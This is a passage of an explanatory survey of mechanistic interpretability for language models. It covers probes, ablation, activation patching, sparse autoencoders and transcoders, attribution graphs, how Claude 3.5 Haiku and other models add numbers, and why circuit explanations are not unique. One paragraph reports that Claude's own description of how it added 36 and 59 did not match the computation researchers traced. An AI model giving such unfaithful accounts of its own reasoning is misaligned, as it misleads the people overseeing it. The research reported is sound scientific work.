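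*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, offers a taxonomy for sorting such explanations. It has four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The paper uses it to map research on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The three explanations above could be placed like this:

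| Explanation | Level of organisation | Mode of analysis | Temporal scope | Scope of generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Connected attention heads | Switching components off | Mainly one run of a trained model | Detailed for small models, less certain for large ones |
| Bayesian inference | The whole model's predictions | Comparison with an ideal learner | One prompt, and the course of training | Small models on artificial tasks, with extensions to large ones |
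| Training data | The data and the ability it produces | Changing the data | The course of training | The data and architectures tested |

These explanations mostly don't compete. Attention heads could carry out something close to Bayesian inference, and the data could explain why they came to do so. Failing to find an explicit probability for each urn among the activations would count against the claim that the model calculates those probabilities one by one. It would not refute Wurgaft and colleagues, who claim only to predict the outputs.

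### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation covers only the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. It leaves out other parts of the system, such as the random choice of a token or a web search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field settled on this scope largely for historical reasons, and that it limits what such explanations can cover. When an assistant writes pages of reasoning and uses other programs before it answers, an account of how the network computed the probabilities for one token explains only a small part of what happened.

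An explanation is ontic if the things it mentions exist. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed it is not an ontic explanation, because there is no aether. Attention heads clearly exist, since anyone can find them in the code. It is harder to show that features exist, because researchers have to infer them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether an activation represents a property, such as that a text is in French. The activation must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. These two tests resemble the criteria of Barez and colleagues. The third test is that the activation can misrepresent the property. For example, inserting the "French" activation while the model reads English should make it respond as if the text were French.

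A causal-mechanistic explanation has to describe how each step leads to the next, with no gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a purpose without describing valves or muscles. By this standard, the account of induction heads in large models is incomplete because it omits what the feed-forward layers contribute.

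A falsifiable explanation rules out some possible results, so an experiment could show it to be wrong. The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning is falsifiable, and Yin and Steinhardt's results count against it for larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, an explanation in which the clock-arithmetic network counts forward one hour at a time would give the right answer every time, but it would not match the network's activations, which show Fourier transforms. Whether more than one explanation could pass even the stricter test is a separate problem.

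### Six requirements

Together, the taxonomy, the definition and the research on in-context learning suggest what a full explanation should provide:

1. A precise target. "In-context learning" is too vague, since the heads that matter depend on whether one measures few-shot accuracy or the loss on later tokens.
2. Identified parts. Anyone with the model's files should be able to find them, and a proposed feature should pass tests like Harding's.
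3. Causal organisation. The explanation should say which part affects which, in what order, and experimenters should check this by changing the parts.
4. New predictions. It should correctly predict results that nobody used to construct it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for the switch to memorising.
5. A stated range of validity, including the sizes and architectures of the models and the kinds of prompts. A head that matters in a model of 70 million weights may hardly matter in one of 7 billion.
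6. An account of origin. This should say what in the data and the training process produced the mechanism. In a much simplified model, for instance, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that three of the 19 quantities that described its training were enough for an induction head to form.

No explanation of in-context learning in large models yet meets all six. The explanation of literal copying in small models without feed-forward layers comes closest. The Bayesian explanation has a precise target and has led to successful new predictions, but it doesn't identify any parts of the model. It is still useful for predicting when a model will start to memorise, though of little use for deciding which component to change.

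### Does looking inside miss the explanation?

Ku and colleagues argue that researchers need several of Marr's levels because work at one level shows what is left to explain at another. For example, the probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1, but when researchers asked GPT-4 for both, its answers systematically departed from this rule. Researchers could identify this error by comparing the answers with those of an ideal reasoner. An account of GPT-4 as an ideal reasoner can't explain the error, so the next step is to study the procedure that produced the answers.

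Researchers draw the boundaries between the levels differently. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. They place the search for the method a model uses at the algorithmic level.

A more basic objection is that explanations aren't inside the model. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that people understand a system when they can act on it and check the effects, which a diagram of its internals rarely lets them do. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff add 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised blood marker and 0.5 for an age over 65, subtract 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart, and refer the patient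 at 2 points or more. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. A raised blood marker would bring the score to 2.5, and everyone could see why the patient was now referred. A chatbot given the same facts may offer a sensible reason for its decision, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the blood result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

They also argue that researchers who look inside a model tend to find categories they built into the analysis themselves, which they may then report as discoveries about the model. Their example is Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found evidence that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. But they had to group features by hand and give the groups names such as "say a capital" to get a readable diagram. The method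 gave satisfactory diagrams for only about 35 per cent of prompts.

The clinic example shows that a mechanism may not help the person using a chatbot, but there may still be one to find. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to everyday use and accept that such methods can help with debugging. The point about categories is more serious for science. People choose the labels, but not what happens when they change the labelled part. In the Dallas study, the researchers altered features and checked whether the effects matched their diagram. Such experiments can expose a bad category, as when "the heads responsible for in-context learning" turned out to cover two different groups. They can't guarantee that the remaining categories are the best ones.

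Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a related objection to claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They consider matching features or circuits to such everyday psychological terms too fragile, and want interpretability to start from behaviour. This fits the requirement for a precise target, because researchers can't tell whether a circuit explains a belief until someone has said what a model with that belief would do differently.

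### A full theory or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about how much of such a list to aim for. Those in what is often called the ambitious programme want to understand a model's whole computation. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they ultimately wanted to reverse-engineer the most advanced models, with hundreds of layers and up to trillions of weights. Researchers in the pragmatic programme start from a particular problem, such as detecting a harmful request, and look inside the model only as far as that helps solve it.

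The argument for seeking ambitious explanations is largely about safety. A tool built to detect a known fault may miss one that nobody has thought of, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that guarantees about a model's behaviour may require very precise explanations. Ambitious explanation can succeed only if people can understand most of what matters in a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and leave open whether it is true. It would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time.

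Pragmatic researchers don't need to settle that question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, and that a rough one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. Better understanding also doesn't always give better control. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact within a model did not show where to edit it.

Function vectors show both the appeal and the weakness of the pragmatic approach. Yin and Steinhardt added them to prompts with shuffled answers, and most of the models recovered much of their accuracy. The method didn't require a complete account of how the later layers use the vector. But it failed in Pythia 2.8B, even though it worked in several other models from the same family. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model's attention heads may be too small for its size. Someone would have to test that guess about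 the mechanism before relying on the method in a new model.

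## How do researchers trace a computation inside a model?

Suppose a model answers "36+59=" with 95, and a researcher wants to know how it got there. There are several different things one could establish about its activations, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, keep them apart with distinctions that neuroscientists worked out over decades. For this sum, the possible findings would be:

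- Some activations carry the information that 36 ends in 6.
- The model uses that information, so changing those activations changes the answer.
- A component has a particular role, such as working out the last digit of the sum.
- The roles are organised in a certain way. For example, one component may feed another, or two may work side by side.
- Something stays constant across prompts, training runs or models, such as the method, even if different components carry it out.

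Hu and colleagues add that every such finding depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

### Probes: is the information there?

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether a layer holds a number's last digit, they run the model on many sums, save the vector h at the number's token, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b for each digit k:

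score for digit k = w_k · h + b_k

The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. The probe picks the digit with the highest score, and researchers test it on numbers they didn't use to fit it. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is right much more often than one time in ten, the layer contains information about the last digit in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

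A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information affected the model's behaviour. If a probe fails, the information could still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

Some methods read activations without training a probe. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and scores the vocabulary with it as if it came from the last layer. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a refinement, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the vector would alter the final vectors at that position and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The reading is then

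lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The lens doesn't show what the activation does on one particular prompt. It may not work on every model either. In a forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Those models are far smaller and older than the Claude models that Anthropic studied.

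### Ablation: does the model need it?

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero, but this can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. So researchers often use mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over many prompts.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to test whether a few neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, could account for its choice of verb. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. They mean-ablated every neuron outside a proposed circuit and calculated

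faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m for the whole model − m with everything ablated)

About 200 neurons were sufficient for a value close to 1. Ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the preference, so the circuit was also necessary in this setting. The formula compares only outputs, so it measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

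Ablation is harder to interpret when other components compensate for the removed one. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the score of the right answer, but when researchers remove it, a later head adds 3 more than usual. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks unimportant. Hu and colleagues report that such self-repair happens after researchers ablate attention heads, and that its extent varies across inputs.

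Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into what looks like the same problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with "Aunt". To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, from continuing with "Sally", they had to alter many of its attention heads, roughly 3 to 10 per cent. They suspected that when one head stopped attending to the name, a later one attended to it instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

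Conversely, a large effect from silencing a component doesn't prove that the component itself performs the task. Silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream.

### Activation patching: where does the difference travel?

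Activation patching replaces activations from a model's run on one prompt with those from its run on another. Because both sets of activations come from real prompts, the method can test something more specific than the effect of removing part of the model. The causal tracing that Hase and colleagues examined is a version of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt.

Take the prompts "36+59=" and "32+59=", whose answers are 95 and 91. For each run, we record the model's score for 95 minus its score for 91. (These scores are called logits.) With invented numbers, the results might be:

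| Run | Score for 95 minus score for 91 |
|---|---|
| 36+59 | 6 |
| 32+59 | −4 |
| 32+59, with the vector at "32" after layer 10 replaced by the one at "36" | 3 |

The two unaltered runs differ by 10, and the patch moves the second one up by 7:

share restored = (3 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 7/10 = 70 per cent

This shows that that vector at layer 10 carries information that distinguishes 36 from 32 and affects the answer, but not what that information is. The two numbers differ in their last digit and slightly in size, so a researcher might next compare 36 with 46, which have the same last digit.

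If patching in a vector restores 70 per cent of the effect, that doesn't make the vector responsible for 70 per cent of the computation. A patch somewhere else might restore 60 per cent, since the same information can pass through both places. A patch at the very start of the model would restore everything, because it amounts to changing the prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: better units?

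Ablation and patching require a decision about what to change. A whole layer does too many things at once, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a large set:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f says how active each feature is, each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstructed vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, researchers train the autoencoder separately and leave the language model unchanged. A common training objective is to make

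‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

as small as possible. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. In the earlier example with features for French, dogs and dates, a successful autoencoder would turn the two overlapping numbers back into three separate readings.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder can show that a few directions reconstruct the activations well and that a given direction tends to be active in certain texts. Researchers still have to change that direction to learn whether the model uses it.

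A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the vector that enters a feed-forward layer and predicts what the layer will output, again using few features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = D^(1→ℓ) a^1 + D^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + D^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

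Here a^ℓ lists the feature activations at layer ℓ, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. Of the 30 million features trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 were active at a typical token.

Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a network that is easier to read. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. This was a fairly demanding test, because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Even if the predictions always matched, the two networks might reach them in different ways.

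### Attribution graphs: how do the parts connect?

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. To draw it, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement network for that prompt. They add error terms containing whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected network's output on that prompt is then identical to the original's. With attention fixed, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

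influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's contribution to another feature is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 give a contribution of 3. These contributions add up to the receiving feature's total input. Researchers then remove minor features, which shrinks the graph of these contributions about tenfold but loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They also group similar features by hand.

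The graph is a set of hypotheses about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. Error terms have no inputs, so the graph can't trace a computation back past them. It also can't explain the attention patterns, because they are copied from the original model. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, it showed only that the model produced "Sally" because the word had occurred earlier. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by breaking down each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. On that prompt, they found that the relevant heads attended to names, especially the name of an aunt or uncle.

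By their own estimate, the team got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition was one of the successes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew the graph for its answer, 95. They could label the features more reliably than usual because they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. From ordinary text alone, they had thought one feature meant "the answer ends in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

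The graph has two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the "6 plus 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path, of intermediate precision.

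The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose we want one that responds whenever two digits add up to 5, and write p and q for what the first and second digits contribute. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

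A feature that reads two digits directly adds a contribution from each and responds when the total exceeds a threshold. The pairs 1+4 and 2+3 use the same four contributions as 1+3 and 2+4, so their combined totals are equal. If 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must too, although neither adds up to 5. No such feature can therefore recognise a sum in a single step from the separate digits.

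The researchers tested the graph by reversing groups of features in Claude itself, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features for the two numbers suppressed the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. When they reversed the "6 plus 9" feature, the answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

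The answer 98 would make sense if Claude had used the remaining digit twice, treating both numbers as ending in 9, but the same explanation predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is reversed, and Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such details. The better evidence is that researchers could disrupt each path separately. This evidence also needs some care, because the intervention method holds part of the model fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the changes in Claude's answers.

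The researchers found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in texts with no explicit sum. In one list of references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence for the feature's role than an ablation would be, because the replacement produced the specific error we would expect if the feature had that role.

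Finally, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before, so Claude's account did not describe how it had computed the answer. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by whatever method improves its predictions.

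### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, approached the same task from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that nine quantities describe much of what the vector for a number a contributes to addition:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

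C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first quantity grows with the number, like a position on a line. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that makes a full turn every T numbers. Combining a line with a circle gives a helix, hence the name.

On the 10-position dial, 36 is at position 6, and adding 59 by turning 59 steps leads to position 5. On the 100-position dial, the same turn leads to position 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method of the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic.

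A good fit between a helix and GPT-J's number vectors shows only that the information is present, so researchers used patching to test whether the model uses it. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted the original number's vector. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting the helix's nine-quantity approximation of that vector raised the score by 7.21, while an approximation built from powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. On three other tasks, including integer division, it did worse than a general statistical summary of the vectors, so GPT-J may also represent numbers in other ways.

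They also traced the order of the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring information about both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. They couldn't isolate how the model gets from two helices to one, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

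Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, and they do match fairly closely. The dial of 10 tracks last digits, as one of Haiku's paths does, while the line carries information about size. But the Haiku account describes the crucial step as looking up a memorised case, while the helix account describes it as a rotation. The accounts also come from different models, and some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit the helix. Researchers can use causal abstraction to investigate whether two such explanations could both be right about one model. This method maps a simple algorithm onto a network and compares the effects of interventions on each.

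More recent work applies these ideas to harder sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would first add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, for February. The small clock-arithmetic transformer doesn't need the second step. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model adds several numbers, its activations cluster by the digit it is about to produce, and within each cluster by the amount carried from the column to the right. So carries can be present in a model's activations, even though Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match its graph.

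### Do researchers need new units at all?

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and some researchers have recently questioned how much it adds. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment using only the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

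Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 publicly available transcoders and found that in the later layers, roughly half of the features active at a given time closely matched a single neuron. They also built a replacement network from only the most active neurons, with one trained correction to their combined output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of networks built from transcoders, though it reproduced the activations less accurately. This suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity to reproduce detail that has little effect on the output.

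Transcoders still work better than neurons for rare and specific features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are also less useful in early layers.

Other researchers are making the existing method faster and less laborious. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for cross-layer transcoders, trained one for a Llama model with a billion weights in 17 hours on a single eight-chip machine. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model take over grouping the features. It identified a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals. This saves a great deal of labour, but the groups still depend on how a person or model described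 each feature.

### What stays constant?

Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what persists when the prompt, training run or model changes, because this can show that researchers have been describing a mechanism at the wrong level. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same while the attention heads that carry it out change. Similarly, separately trained autoencoders may learn different individual features that together span the same broader set of directions.

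The evidence on addition still comes from only a few models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in all three of theirs, although it influenced the answers less in Llama than in the other two. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model as in Haiku. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models treat a number such as 36 as a single token. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, splits it into a 3 and a 6, so it would have to combine the digits before it could use a helix of this kind.

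## Can different explanations fit the same model equally well?

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. One way to compute it is "either, but not both": check whether at least one input is true, then rule out the case in which both are. Another is "one without the other": check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and answer "true" if either check succeeds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the steps are:

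| Inputs | Either | Both | Either, but not both | First without second | Second without first | One without the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The answers in bold agree on all four possible inputs, so someone who sees only the outputs can never tell which procedure a device uses.

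The intermediate steps do differ. For the inputs 1, 1, "either" and "both" are 1, while the two "without" steps are 0. But the steps in a neural network aren't labeled. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when neither input is true, 0.8 when one is, and 1.7 when both are. The neuron computes "either" if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and "both" if we set the threshold at 1.2 instead.

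### Counting the explanations of a small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

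Researchers often look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", using any cutoff between values counted as 0 and values counted as 1 that gave consistent results. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

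Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps. They check a match with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which they use the algorithm to predict the result. Suppose we suspect that a group of neurons carries out the "either" step.

1. Run the network on a source input, say 1, 1, and record the group's activations.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 0, 0, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
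3. Make the same change in the algorithm. "Either" becomes 1, as it was for the source, while "both" stays 0 as in the base, so the algorithm now answers 1.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

If the group held "first without second" instead, the swap would leave the answer at 0, because that step is 0 for both inputs. So the intervention can separate two hypotheses that the outputs could not. With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs of base and source, and the score is

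interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which the two answers match / all pairs

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found that 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to neurons got a perfect score of 1. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions. This is somewhat encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. But a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had the problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

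Some of these explanations may not be real rivals, since two circuits can differ by only one redundant neuron. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, even when the team repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the team built to use different components for two different rules. The circuits from each Pythia model therefore appear to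 describe a single mechanism in different ways.

In other cases, the alternative explanations share no neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as who is the enemy of the hero of *The Lion King* (the hero is Simba and his enemy is Scar). Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero could make a small model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

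### A mapping for every algorithm

Causal abstraction turns the interchange test into a general definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping between them makes interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(network under intervention i)) = Run(algorithm under intervention ω(i))

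where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the interventions. We can run the altered network and translate the result, or translate the alteration and run the algorithm, and we should end up in the same place.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires the mapping to give each one its own set of neurons. Since a feature may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually apply a transformation φ to the activation vector first and give each variable its own part of the transformed vector. An interchange intervention applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces the variable's part of the transformed base vector with the same part from the source, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back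 into activations. The network then continues as usual.

Most studies allow only rotations for φ, which amounts to assuming that features are directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

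- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough φ can use them to determine which input the network received and calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm, even one that the network never computes. In effect, φ runs the algorithm and uses the network's activations only to identify the input. A swap then usually creates a combination that no real input produces, so φ⁻¹ can map it to activations chosen to make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that suitable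 activations exist, and some always remain unused because countably many inputs can't fill a continuous space.

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. If a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping connects its states to the program's states, then even a rock could be said to run any program. These "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that only some mappings should count, and Geiger and colleagues link them to the debate about neural networks.

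Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, because a theorem that such mappings exist doesn't show that researchers would find one. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they looked for has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. When the mapping φ was a neural network, intervention accuracy was close to perfect even for the two smallest models, which can't do the task. It reached 100 per cent for models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so φ must have learned the algorithm during its own training.

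The theorem assumes a network that does the task, so these experiments extended the result to cases it doesn't cover. Other experiments did not reach the fit that should be possible under the theorem. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small to fit this algorithm.

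### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders start from the activations rather than a proposed algorithm, but their results aren't unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They matched up the features in each pair and counted a match as shared if the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in a small Pythia model, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

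Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to such things as punctuation and fragments of words.

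Individual unstable features rarely came back, but the directions they covered together did. For comparison, we can describe any place on a map by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and north-west. The two pairs share no direction, but they cover the same flat surface. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, but those in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

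This is a plausible explanation for GPT-2, though they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature. The region that the unstable features share is also large, by one measure covering about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so finding it again doesn't show which properties the model represents there. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they gave an autoencoder more features, so the fairly reassuring figures for GPT-2 may not hold for the much larger autoencoders that researchers train on current models.

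### Narrowing the choice

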